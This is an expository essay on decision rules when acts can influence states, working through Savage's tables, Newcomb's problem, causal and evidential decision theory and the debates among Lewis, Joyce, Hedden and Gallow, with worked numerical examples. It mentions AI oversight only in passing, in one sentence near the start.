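# Choosing when your acts alter the states: decision rules without act-state independence, and AI systems whose overseers react

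## The independence assumption and two cases that break it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that affects the result. Under its standard rule, she lists the possible states of the world, judges how probable each one is, and picks the act whose results are best on average, weighted by those probabilities. The rule is simplest when the probability of each state is the same whichever act she chooses, an assumption called act-state independence. Taking an umbrella, for example, does not make rain more likely. But studying changes a student's chance of passing, a large stake may change how hard an opponent plays, and an AI system's conduct may change how closely people check it.

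Philosophers and economists have several ways of doing without the assumption, and these do not always agree. Much of the disagreement arises because an act can be correlated with a state either by helping to cause it or merely by being evidence for it, and the probability of the state given the act does not distinguish the two.

### The decision table

In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) introduced his theory of choice with the example of a cook making an omelet. The cook has five good eggs in a bowl and three options for a sixth, which is unbroken and may be rotten.

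| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

The rows are acts, the columns are states, and each cell holds the outcome that the act and state together determine. Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, Savage would split the two columns into four so that each cell again holds one definite outcome. His definitions do not mention any influence of the act on the state. The assumption that there is none is easy to miss in this example because the egg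 was already good or rotten before the cook picked it up.

To compare the rows, the agent needs utilities, which measure how much she wants each outcome, and subjective probabilities, or credences, which measure how strongly she believes in each state on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a mushroom that is either a tasty paddy straw (credence 0.8) or a lethal death cap (0.2). Eating it has utility +1 if it is a paddy straw and -100 if it is a death cap, while going hungry has utility -1 in either state. The expected utility of eating is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (-100) = -19.2 and that of going hungry is -1, so the agent should not eat the mushroom.

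Sometimes she can skip the multiplication. One act dominates another if its outcome is better in every state, and Schwarz leaves it to his readers to show that a dominant act always maximises expected utility. The proof is short. Write u(A, s) for the utility of act A in state s. If both rows use the same probabilities, then

EU(A) - EU(B) = Σ P(s) × [u(A, s) - u(B, s)].

When A dominates B every bracket is positive, and so is the sum, whatever the probabilities are. But the subtraction goes through only because both acts share one P(s). If the weights differ from row to row, the difference becomes

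Σ P(s given A) × u(A, s) - Σ P(s given B) × u(B, s),

and now A can be better in every column and still come out behind.

### One probability for each column

In Savage's formula, the probability of a state s, P(s), does not depend on the act f. The expected utility of f is U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s), where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) summarizes states in Savage's theory as the features of the world over which the agent has no control. Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that Savage attached probabilities to the columns of the decision table, so he could represent only probabilities that stay the same in every row.

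This restriction also served his larger aim, which was to read a person's beliefs off her choices. If she would rather stake a prize on event E than on event F, she presumably thinks E more likely. This inference holds only if the prize itself doesn't change how likely E and F are. One of Savage's axioms, P4, requires in effect that changing the size of the prize never reverses her preference between the events. Another axiom, the sure-thing principle, allows a person comparing two acts to ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains how dependence undermines this principle. If the shared outcome is very good and one act makes the state in which it occurs more likely, that act has an advantage that the agent overlooks when she ignores that state.

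Savage's method of measuring a person's beliefs risks being circular. The theorist must first set up a table whose states she regards as independent of her acts, and knowing which states those are requires already knowing something about her beliefs. *States and Eventualities*, a paper on the notion of a state in axiomatic theories like Savage's, reaches a related conclusion. It treats a state as an "eventuality" that the theorist tacitly assumes is independent of the process by which he observes the person's preferences. The difficulty is worse for measuring beliefs than for everyday use of Savage's formula, because someone who already has her probabilities can still use the formula if she has chosen suitable states.

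### Three kinds of independence

Which columns are suitable depends on what "independent" means, and Schwarz distinguishes three senses. Two propositions are logically independent if all four combinations of truth and falsity are possible. A is probabilistically independent of B if learning B would not change the agent's credence in A, that is, if P(A given B) = P(A). A is causally independent of B if whether B is true has no causal influence on whether A is true.

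Logical independence is too weak. A student can study and fail, or not study and pass, so passing is logically independent of studying, even though studying clearly makes passing more likely. Decision theorists disagree about which of the other two senses to require. Requiring states to be probabilistically independent of acts leads to evidential decision theory (EDT), while requiring causal independence leads to causal decision theory (CDT).

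Both requirements rule out the same columns in most ordinary cases, because an act that influences a state usually changes its probability too. They differ when an act is evidence about a state that it cannot affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, because it suggests that the coin is biased toward heads, but the first toss doesn't affect the second.

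Robert Nozick, a philosopher at Harvard, gave a more disturbing example, which he retold in 1974 in a *Scientific American* column, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards scholarship. T did not have the gene. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he notices that choosing the academic life would be strong evidence that S was his father, so he takes up baseball to make it less likely that he has the disease. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. Who the father was depends on the man's career probabilistically but not causally. This kind of dependence, where the act is evidence about the state without influencing it, is predictive dependence.

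### The student who reasons herself out of studying

With causal dependence the failure of the ordinary table is easy to see, and nobody disputes it. A student is wondering whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, she reasons, then studying is wasted effort. If she is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. Therefore she should not study. Schwarz gives the four outcomes these utilities:

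| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | -8 |
| Don't study | 5 | -2 |

Not studying is better by 4 in the first column and by 6 in the second. If the probability of passing, p, is the same for both acts, the expected advantage of not studying is 4p + 6(1 - p), which is at least 4, so no value of p makes studying worthwhile.

She has ignored the effect of studying on her chance of passing, which is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. With those probabilities, studying has an expected value of 1 × 0.9 + (-8) × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 5 × 0.2 + (-2) × 0.8 = -0.6, so studying is better. Her argument compared passing after study with passing without it, and failing after study with failing without it. But in most of the cases in which she studies and passes, she would have failed without studying. Those cases call for a diagonal comparison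 in the table, between passing after study (1) and failing without it (-2), which her argument omitted.

An act's influence on the state does not by itself reverse the ranking. If studying raised her chance of passing from 0.2 only to 0.8, it would be worth 0.8 - 1.6 = -0.8, and she would do better to enjoy herself. The ranking also survives in another of Schwarz's problems, where the state is somebody else's behaviour. You can go to party A or party B, you like A better, and you want to avoid Bob, who wants to be wherever you are. There is an even chance that he finds out where you are going and follows; otherwise he picks a party at random. The utilities at A are 1 with Bob there and 5 without him, and at B they are 0 and 3. If you gave Bob a fixed probability of 0.5 of being at either party, A would be worth 3 and B would be worth 1.5. In fact he will be at your party with probability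 0.75, whichever you choose, so the values drop to 2 and 0.75, and A is still better.

### The Big Bet and the Small Bet

In the following invented case, no act is dominant, and dependence does change the choice. A bettor is about to play a match and must take one of two bets on herself. Let W be the event that she wins the match, and assume that her utility equals the amount won or lost on the bet.

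| | W | not W |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bet | +100 | -100 |
| Small Bet | +10 | -10 |

Suppose first that her probability of winning is 0.6 whichever bet she takes. The Big Bet is then worth 0.6 × 100 - 0.4 × 100 = +20 and the Small Bet is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = +2, so she should take the Big Bet.

Now suppose P(W) is 0.4 given the Big Bet and 0.6 given the Small Bet. The Small Bet is still worth +2, but the Big Bet is worth 0.4 × 100 - 0.6 × 100 = -20, so with these weights she should bet small.

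No single probability for the W column could produce both values. A bet of size x on an event of probability p is worth x(2p - 1), so the Big Bet is worth -20 only if p is 0.4, and at 0.4 the Small Bet loses 2. At an intermediate value of 0.5, both bets are worth nothing. A bettor who uses one number for the column is therefore making a different mistake from misjudging her skill, and a better estimate of that number will not correct it. A fairly small effect on her chance of winning can also reverse the choice. Against a Small Bet worth +2, the Big Bet is better only if her chance of winning it is above 0.51, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 would be enough.

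The case also violates Savage's axiom about the size of prizes. If the bettor can bet on a fair coin instead of the match, at the same stakes, she prefers the match when 10 is at stake (+2 against 0) and the coin when 100 is at stake (0 against -20). An observer who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude from the small stakes that she thinks W more likely than heads, and from the large stakes that she thinks it less likely. These conclusions conflict because the stake is connected with the event, which Savage's method does not allow for, and not because she is confused.

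Two different stories could explain the figures 0.4 and 0.6. In the causal version, her bet affects how hard her opponent plays. He sees the stake before play begins. He is relaxed when it is 10, but he tries harder when it is 100, and her chance of winning drops to 0.4.

In the predictive version, a forecaster studied the bettor last night, predicted which bet she would take, and arranged the match accordingly, with a strong opponent if he expected the Big Bet and a weaker one if he expected the Small Bet. The opponent never hears about the bet. The forecaster is usually right, so her taking the Big Bet is evidence that she faces the strong opponent, and given that bet she again has a 0.4 chance of winning. But the opponent has already been chosen by the time she bets, so her choice cannot affect which opponent she faces.

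A record of past matches could be identical in both versions, with big bettors winning four times in ten and small bettors six times in ten. To tell the versions apart, one would have to intervene, for instance by hiding the stake from the opponent. That would restore the big bettor's chances in the causal version but leave them unchanged in the predictive one.

### Newcomb's problem

The forecaster in the predictive version resembles the more famous predictor in Newcomb's problem. William Newcomb, a physicist at what is now the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, thought of the puzzle in 1960, by Schwarz's dating, and Nozick introduced it to philosophy in a 1969 essay. In Nozick's restatement in Gardner's column, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. You may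 take both boxes or only the second. The being put the million in the second box if he predicted that you would take only that box. He left it empty if he predicted that you would take both or let some random event decide for you. You know all of this, and by the time you choose, he has already made his prediction and either put the million in the box or left it empty.

| | Predicted: only the second box | Predicted: both boxes |
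|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument for taking only the second box is that people who do so nearly always find a million dollars in it, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the contents no longer change and, whatever they are, taking both gets you $1,000 more. Nozick found both arguments powerful and thought the problem was to explain what is wrong with one of them. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with an attempt at a solution, 89 would take only the second box, 37 would take both, and five recommended some form of cheating. The other 17 objected to the set-up. Thirteen of them believed that its conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four believed that such a predictor could not exist.

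These letters don't show which answer is right, but some of them suggest that readers were not all solving the same problem. One correspondent claimed that the case is equivalent to one in which the human moves first and in the open. That turns a predictive dependence into a causal one, and if it were true there would be no dispute. Schmidtz and Wright suspect that much one-boxing comes from reading the problem this way. Nozick can stipulate that your choice has no influence on the box, but people may not quite believe him with a million dollars at stake, especially if they picture the box on a stage above a magician's trapdoor. As a test, Schmidtz and Wright imagine that you are walking out with the closed second box under your arm when somebody runs up and offers you the other $1,000. They think it is uncontroversial that you should accept.

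The suspicion probably accounts for some one-boxers, but it cannot account for those who accept the stipulation, agree that they can't affect the contents, and still point out that one-boxers get rich. Their dispute with two-boxers is about whether a predictive dependence should count in a decision at all, which it does under EDT but not under CDT.

In Newcomb's table, as in the student's, one row is better in every column, and the probabilities of the columns vary with the row. The student's probabilities vary because studying affects the exam result, which is why everyone rejects her dominance argument, but taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem does not empty the second box.

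In the betting table, the Big Bet is better by 90 if W occurs and worse by 90 if it does not, so neither bet dominates. This makes the predictive version harder in one respect than Newcomb's problem for an agent who holds fixed whatever she cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, she doesn't need to estimate how likely the million is, because two boxes are better than one by $1,000 either way. In the betting case, she needs a fixed probability for W, and she should take the Big Bet if it is above 0.5 and the Small Bet if it is below. The two figures she has, 0.4 and 0.6, fall on opposite sides of 0.5, and which is closer to the truth depends on which bet she is going to take.

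## Redescribing the states so that acts cannot alter them

The bettor whose opponent tries harder against a large stake cannot assign a single probability to winning, because her bet affects whether she wins. But her bet does not affect some other facts about the match, such as whether this opponent would beat her if she bet big and lose to her if she bet small. If that is true, her bet only determines which of the two results occurs. She can go back to Savage's formula, with a single probability for each state, if she uses facts like this one as her states.

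### A result for every act

To construct the new states, she lists her acts and the possible results of the match. Each state assigns a result to each act, so two bets and two results give four states.

| | Wins either way | Wins only with the Small Bet | Wins only with the Big Bet | Loses either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Big Bet | +100 | -100 | +100 | -100 |
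| Small Bet | +10 | +10 | -10 | -10 |

The probabilities come from her chances of winning, 0.4 with the Big Bet and 0.6 with the Small Bet, plus the assumption that a large stake never helps her. That assumption puts 0 on winning only with the Big Bet. Her 0.4 chance with the Big Bet must then come entirely from the column in which she wins either way, the Small Bet needs another 0.2 to reach 0.6, and 0.4 is left over for losing either way. Savage's formula gives

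EU(Big Bet) = 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (-100) + 0 × 100 + 0.4 × (-100) = -20

EU(Small Bet) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0 × (-10) + 0.4 × (-10) = +2.

These are the values she got earlier by using a different probability of W in each row, but now both rows share their weights.

She could drop the assumption that a large stake never helps. If some opponents play worse under pressure, she might assign probability 0.1 to winning only with the Big Bet and 0.3 to each of the other columns. The bets would still be worth -20 and +2, because the value of a bet depends only on the total probability of the columns in which it wins. This is fortunate because she plays the match once, with one bet, and will never observe how it would have gone with the other.

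We can redescribe the states in the student's table in the same way. If studying never makes her fail, she has a 0.2 chance of passing either way, a 0.7 chance of passing only if she studies, and a 0.1 chance of failing either way. Her dominance argument left out the comparison of studying and passing with not studying and failing. That comparison is now in the column where she passes only if she studies, and studying is better there by 3.

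With n acts and m results there are mⁿ states, since each act can have any of the m results. Ten acts and ten results give a table with ten billion columns, although most of these states will usually have a probability of zero.

### Acts that nobody could perform

Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, calls the full set of these states the canonical state space. He traces it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, by way of Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), and recommends it to economists because using it requires them to specify what a state describes. It also exposes a difficulty in Savage's theory, which counts every function from states to outcomes as an act and requires the agent to have preferences among all of them. Once the states specify what each available act would yield, many of those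 functions make no sense.

Schipper's example has two actions, owning a firm and not owning it, and two consequences, $100 and $0. This gives four states and sixteen acts, or functions from states to consequences. In one state the agent gets $0 whether or not she owns the firm, yet eight of the acts assign her $100 there. Schipper calls such acts incoherent. Only four of the sixteen are coherent: owning, not owning, and two contracts that make ownership depend on the state. Every constant act, which has the same consequence in all states, is incoherent. A guaranteed +100 for the bettor is also incoherent, because no bet open to her pays anything in the state where she would lose either way. Savage cannot easily give up constant acts, because his fifth postulate, as *Context-dependent Utilities* describes it, requires two that the agent does not value equally.

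Schipper considers three solutions and finds none satisfactory. One is to keep only the states in which every consequence is available through some act. For the bettor, with winning and losing as the consequences, this would delete the states in which she wins either way or loses either way, which together have probability 0.8. Schipper objects that the agent's choices do not show that she gives the deleted states no weight.

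He illustrates the danger with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on green, and also prefer $100 on green-or-blue to $100 on red-or-blue. With the three colours as states, this pattern violates the sure-thing principle. But suppose that a participant slightly distrusts the experimenter, and that her doubts amount to adding one brown ball to the urn, on which the two bets she prefers pay and the other two do not. If there are 30 balls of each of the other colours, the bets on red and green are worth about $34 and $33, and those on green-or-blue and red-or-blue about $67 and $66. Her choices therefore maximise expected value, but an experimenter who leaves the brown ball out of the states will misread them as violating the sure-thing principle.

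Alternatively, the theorist could keep all the states and admit only coherent acts. This leaves far fewer choices from which to infer beliefs, and the agent's choices cannot reveal the probability of a state in which all acts have the same consequence. That gap is harmless under expected utility, because such a state adds the same amount to every act, but it matters under other rules, such as judging each act by its lowest expected value across several candidate probability distributions. Schipper constructs a case in which an agent who follows that rule reverses her choice when she leaves out a state in which she loses $36 whatever she does.

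The remaining option is to tolerate incoherent acts. Robert Aumann complained to Savage in a 1971 letter that the theory allowed acts like getting sunshine if it rains and rain otherwise. Savage replied that he found this "fanciful" but not nonsense, and that he would live with such acts until something better came along. Schipper thinks nothing better has come along since.

None of this is a problem for the bettor, who has only two bets to compare. But she does need to be clear about what "would" means in "what would result from every act", and Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on that meaning.

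### Two partitions of Newcomb's problem

Pairing each act in Newcomb's problem with one of its two possible results again gives four states.

| | Million there either way | Box empty either way | Predictor right either way | Predictor wrong either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

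If you hold the contents of the box fixed when you ask what each act would yield, only the columns "million there" and "box empty" can have nonzero probability, because the other two require the contents to vary with your choice. If the probability that the million is there is p, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so you should take both whatever p is.

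If you hold the predictor's accuracy fixed instead, all the probability goes to "predictor right" and "predictor wrong". Suppose that he is right 95 per cent of the time about either choice. These are the figures in Schwarz's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, and they give

EU(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 1,001,000 = 51,000.

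Neither act dominates in these columns, and one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. Its expected payoff would still be higher with a much worse predictor, as long as he was right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Both calculations use Savage's formula correctly, with one probability per column, and each uses states that are independent of the act in only one sense. The contents of the box are causally independent of your choice but not probabilistically independent of it, because the million is 95 per cent likely if you take one box and 5 per cent likely if you take both. The states "predictor right" and "predictor wrong" are probabilistically independent of your choice but not causally independent of it. Learning what you chose would not change anyone's confidence that he got it right, but your choice affects whether he did. If he predicted one box, taking both proves him wrong.

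So the construction that worked for the bettor and the student does not settle Newcomb's problem. Schwarz remarks that each side accuses the other of the student's mistake. Two-boxers think "predictor right" is like "will pass", because the agent's act helps bring it about, while one-boxers think the contents of the box are like "will pass", because their probability varies with the act.

### Dependency hypotheses and the formula for CDT

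Causal decision theory requires causally independent states. David Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton, gave the theory a general form in his 1981 paper *Causal Decision Theory*. His states are dependency hypotheses, maximally specific propositions about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. If K stands for a dependency hypothesis, the utility of an act A is

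U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K),

where V(A and K) is how good it would be to do A if K were true. P(K) does not vary with A, and this is what separates the formula from a rule that weights outcomes by the probability of the state given the act.

Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses, one for a full box and one for an empty box, and the formula gives two-boxing a $1,000 advantage. In the causal version of the betting case, the four columns of the bettor's table can serve as the hypotheses. In the predictive version, the opponent is already in place, so the columns in which her bet makes the difference have probability 0. That leaves only P(W), the number she could not determine before.

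The founders of causal decision theory did not all use Lewis's formula. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, orders their versions by how much each assumes to be determinate about what would happen if the agent chose differently. Gibbard and Harper assume the most. Following a proposal that Robert Stalnaker made in a letter to Lewis, they weight each outcome O by the probability of a counterfactual conditional:

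U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, O would result) × V(O).

This works if there is always one outcome that A would produce. Gallow shows how it can fail otherwise. Suppose you can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If nothing settles how the coin would land, then "if you bet, you would lose $99" and "if you bet, you would lose $100" are both untrue. Both conditionals have probability 0, so the formula gives the bet a utility of 0 and permits you to take it, even though you would lose at least $99.

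Lewis avoids this by letting a dependency hypothesis specify only chances. The bettor then doesn't need four columns, because she can be certain of a single hypothesis K, under which her chance of winning would be 0.4 with the Big Bet and 0.6 with the Small Bet. V(Big Bet and K) follows directly from these chances and is -20.

Brian Skyrms also allows for chances, but he preferred not to build his theory on counterfactuals, which he thought ambiguous. In his version, K lists the factors outside the agent's influence, and a second sum covers the factors C that she may influence:

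U(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C given K and A) × u(C, K, A).

Suppose two thirds of possible opponents are touchy and one third are placid. If the bettor bets small, she beats either kind with probability 0.6. If she bets big, she still beats a placid opponent with probability 0.6, but a touchy one with only 0.3. Her bet can affect the result of the match but not the opponent's temperament. The Big Bet is worth -40 against a touchy opponent and +20 against a placid one. The average, 2/3 × (-40) + 1/3 × 20, is again -20.

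The philosopher James Joyce assumes even less than Lewis and Skyrms. He asks what the chance is that, if you had one more child than you ever actually have, she would grow up to be a dentist, and he answers that the facts do not support any particular number. His version, like an earlier one by Howard Sobel, uses a procedure called imaging. For each possible world, the theorist takes its probability and moves it to the world, or spreads it over the worlds, that might have been actual if A had been done. The resulting probabilities, written P^A, go into the formula

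U(A) = Σ P^A(W) × V(W),

where W now ranges over possible worlds. In Newcomb's problem, a world in which you take one box and find a million passes its probability to a world in which you take both and get $1,001,000. The probability that the million is there comes out the same for both acts.

Gallow proves that these formulas agree when their background assumptions hold. If every act has a determinate outcome, and outcomes settle everything the agent cares about, Gibbard and Harper's formula matches Lewis's. If the chances are determinate and the agent has no special evidence about the future, Joyce's formula does too. All of them favour two-boxing and give -20 and +2 in the causal betting case.

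They also all need counterfactuals, or a substitute for them, that hold the past fixed. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and you have just taken both boxes. It sounds right to say that if you had taken one box, he would have foreseen it and you would be a millionaire. It can also sound right to say that you would have nothing, since that box was empty. CDT requires the second reading. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which defends one-boxing, doubts that ordinary English supports this reading in general. For example, we readily say of a man who insists on eight hours' sleep that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten, which changes what he did the night before. But the paper grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate what their conditional means. This concession seems right, because the dispute is over which conditional should guide a choice, and English usage will not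 settle that.

### Why take both boxes?

Lewis accused noncausal decision theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". One-boxing would be good news because it indicates that the million is in the box, but it doesn't cause the million to be there. Two-boxers think people should choose acts to bring about good results, not to get evidence of them.

Schwarz develops an argument from Nozick that illustrates the point. A friend who helped prepare the boxes, and knows what is in them, will signal whether you would do better to take one box or both. If the second box is empty, she will signal "both", so that you get $1,000 rather than nothing. If it contains the million, she will also signal "both", so that you get $1,001,000. You know her advice in advance, so you don't need to see the signal, and she need not even exist. Schwarz adds that expected utility was supposed to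 help people who don't know which act is best in light of all the facts. In Newcomb's problem you do know which act is best, and the only thing you don't know is how much you will get.

This argument needs care, because a similar one would mislead the student. A friend who knew that the student would pass could tell her that studying was a waste of effort, and she would probably fail if she took that advice. She would get better advice from a friend who knew that she would pass only if she studied. The informed friend's advice is therefore safe to follow only if it is based on facts that the act cannot change.

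One-boxers could reply by imagining a different friend, who knows whether the prediction is right. The prediction is right 95 per cent of the time, and when it is, she will advise taking one box, because one box then yields $1,000,000 and both yield $1,000. But she can't know whether the prediction is right unless she already knows what you are going to do, whereas Nozick's friend only has to look in the box. That difference favours the two-boxers, though someone who cares only about how probable the million is given each act can still deny that it matters.

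The two sides also disagree about whether to pay to avoid information. In another of Schwarz's examples, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the box unless you pay him £100,000. A one-boxer who follows the probabilities given each act should pay. If she saw inside the box, she would take both boxes whatever she found, and people who take both can expect about £51,000. Paying leaves her with an expected £850,000. A two-boxer thinks it absurd to pay that much to remain ignorant of something relevant to the decision.

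Defenders of one-boxing usually reply that one-boxers end up rich. Schwarz answers that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by buying the more expensive ticket. The one-boxers who found a million were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller sum. Two-boxers were mostly choosing between $0 and $1,000. The comparison is good but imperfect. A traveller can look up her bank balance, so buying a ticket gives her no new evidence about it, whereas your choice is the best evidence you have about the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal decision theorists can also accept that, before the prediction is made, it would be rational to become disposed to one-box. They deny only that this makes one-boxing rational afterwards.

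### Causes or counterfactuals

Some of those who would take both boxes disagree about what makes causal decision theory causal. Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, defends evaluating an action by the outcomes that would likely occur if you performed it. He argues that this view is different from causal decision theory, properly so called, and better than it. In reply, Gallow argues that the founders of causal decision theory held Hedden's view all along, or something very close to it.

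In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken, and somebody has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you make the effort to throw one too, your rock will knock the other aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause a good result, but there is no point in throwing because the window will break anyway. Hedden takes this to count against the idea that you should do what is likely to cause good results. Gallow agrees that the idea is wrong but denies that causal decision theory depends on it. The theory is about influencing whether an event happens, which he distinguishes from causing the event. If you threw, you would cause the window to break, and might owe someone a new one, but you have no influence on whether it breaks.

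In another case, you want to go for a walk before dinner and hope for cake rather than jello. Hedden suspects that a causal theory will leave out the value of the walk itself, because walking does not cause you to walk. Lewis's formula includes that value, because V applies to the act together with the state. Gallow assumes that each thing you want adds 2 to the value of the outcome and that cake has a probability of 1/2 whatever you do. The formula then gives walking a utility of 3 and staying at home 1.

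The remaining case is harder. Let Q be the proposition that the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together entail that you take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q | not Q |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | +$1 | -$10 |
| Bet B | +$10 | -$1 |

Bet B looks better in both columns, but Q is false if you take B, so nobody who takes B can win $10 with it. Hedden argues that Q and not-Q describe matters outside your causal control, which would commit causal decision theorists to B, although A is plainly the better choice. Gallow replies that Lewis required every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every available act. Q is incompatible with B, so it cannot be a dependency hypothesis.

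Which option Lewis's theory favours depends on how you interpret "if I had chosen otherwise". If the distant past would have been slightly different, then A would win $1 and B would lose $1, so the theory favours A. If the past would have been the same and a small violation of the actual laws would have allowed your choice, then the theory favours A only if you are already more than 9/11 confident that you will take it. This result is odd, but Hedden's theory also gives it if it uses the same counterfactuals. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) likewise hold that deterministic cases do not undermine the counterfactual model of deliberation, and that the lesson concerns which counterfactuals are relevant to it.

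Gallow has the stronger case about what the founders meant, but whichever name is used, the analysis relies on counterfactuals in all three cases. One substantive disagreement remains. Lewis and Skyrms thought that the chance of an outcome could be determinate even if the outcome was not. Hedden doubts that anyone who gives up determinate outcomes can keep determinate chances. If he had to give up determinate outcomes, he would turn to something like Joyce's imaging.

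## Weighting outcomes by the probability of the state given the act

Causal decision theory requires states that the agent's act cannot influence, which usually means working out what would have happened if she had acted differently. Evidential decision theory (EDT) avoids that question. Richard Jeffrey, who set the theory out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), allowed the agent to use any states she likes and let their probabilities vary from one act to another. The value of an act A is

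V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × V(A and S),

where P(S given A) is her credence in the state S on the supposition that she does A. Each row of the table has its own set of weights. The student's 0.1 for studying and -0.6 for not studying came from this rule, and so did the bettor's first calculation of -20 for the Big Bet and +2 for the Small Bet.

### The same answer from any set of states

In Jeffrey's theory acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and every proposition has both a probability and a value. The value of a proposition is the average value of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by how probable each world is given the proposition:

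V(A) = Σ P(w given A) × V(w).

Now take any partition, meaning a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. If A and S are both true in a world w, then P(w given A) = P(S given A) × P(w given A and S). Collecting the worlds that belong to each S gives

V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × [Σ P(w given A and S) × V(w)].

The expression in brackets is V(A and S), so this is Jeffrey's rule. The formula we started from did not mention S, so the answer cannot depend on which partition the agent chose. She therefore doesn't need to look for states that are independent of her acts.

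In Newcomb's problem, when each state had the same probability whatever the act, the states "million there" and "box empty" favoured taking both boxes, while "predictor right" and "predictor wrong" favoured taking one. Under Jeffrey's rule, with a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time, the first pair of states makes taking one box worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and taking both worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, the same values that the second pair gave before.

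The states don't even have to settle the outcome. In the predictive version of the betting case, suppose that the forecaster is right 75 per cent of the time, and that the bettor beats the strong opponent with probability 0.3 and the weak one with probability 0.7. Those numbers reproduce her overall chances of 0.4 with the Big Bet and 0.6 with the Small Bet. The Big Bet is worth -40 against the strong opponent and +40 against the weak one, and the Small Bet is worth -4 and +4. With the opponent's strength as the state,

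V(Big Bet) = 0.75 × (-40) + 0.25 × 40 = -20

V(Small Bet) = 0.25 × (-4) + 0.75 × 4 = +2,

just as when the states were winning and losing.

She can also drop the states and use the possible outcomes as the partition:

V(A) = Σ P(O given A) × V(O).

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example where the state-free formula is easier to use. You can have £10 for certain, or £20 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Nobody will toss the coin if you take the £10, so it is hard to say which states belong in the table. The state-free formula uses only the chance of each payment given each choice, and it values both options at £10.

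Schwarz mentions two further attractions of this rule. First, probabilistic independence has an exact definition, whereas causal influence is so obscure that Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. Second, V(A) measures how desirable the agent finds it that A be true, so a causal decision theorist has to say that a rational person sometimes knowingly picks the act she finds less desirable.

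The rule needs probabilities given acts, and these may be more problematic than they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the usual definition, in which P(O given A) is P(A and O) divided by P(A). This requires the agent to have a probability for her own act. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that someone freely deciding whether to do A should not consult her beliefs about whether she will do it. An evidentialist can remove P(A) from the formula by taking conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division.

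### What preferences reveal

Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability function and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, her utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit. To prove this, he had to assume preferences among acts that nobody could perform. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks only propositions, such as "I take the Big Bet" or "it rains tomorrow". The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem for this theory in the 1960s.

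The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem assumes that her ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that it covers a rich set of propositions, each of which she could divide into more specific ones without end. Two further axioms matter most. One of them, Averaging, applies when A and B cannot both be true. If she prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them, and if she is indifferent between A and B, she must also be indifferent between either one and "A or B".

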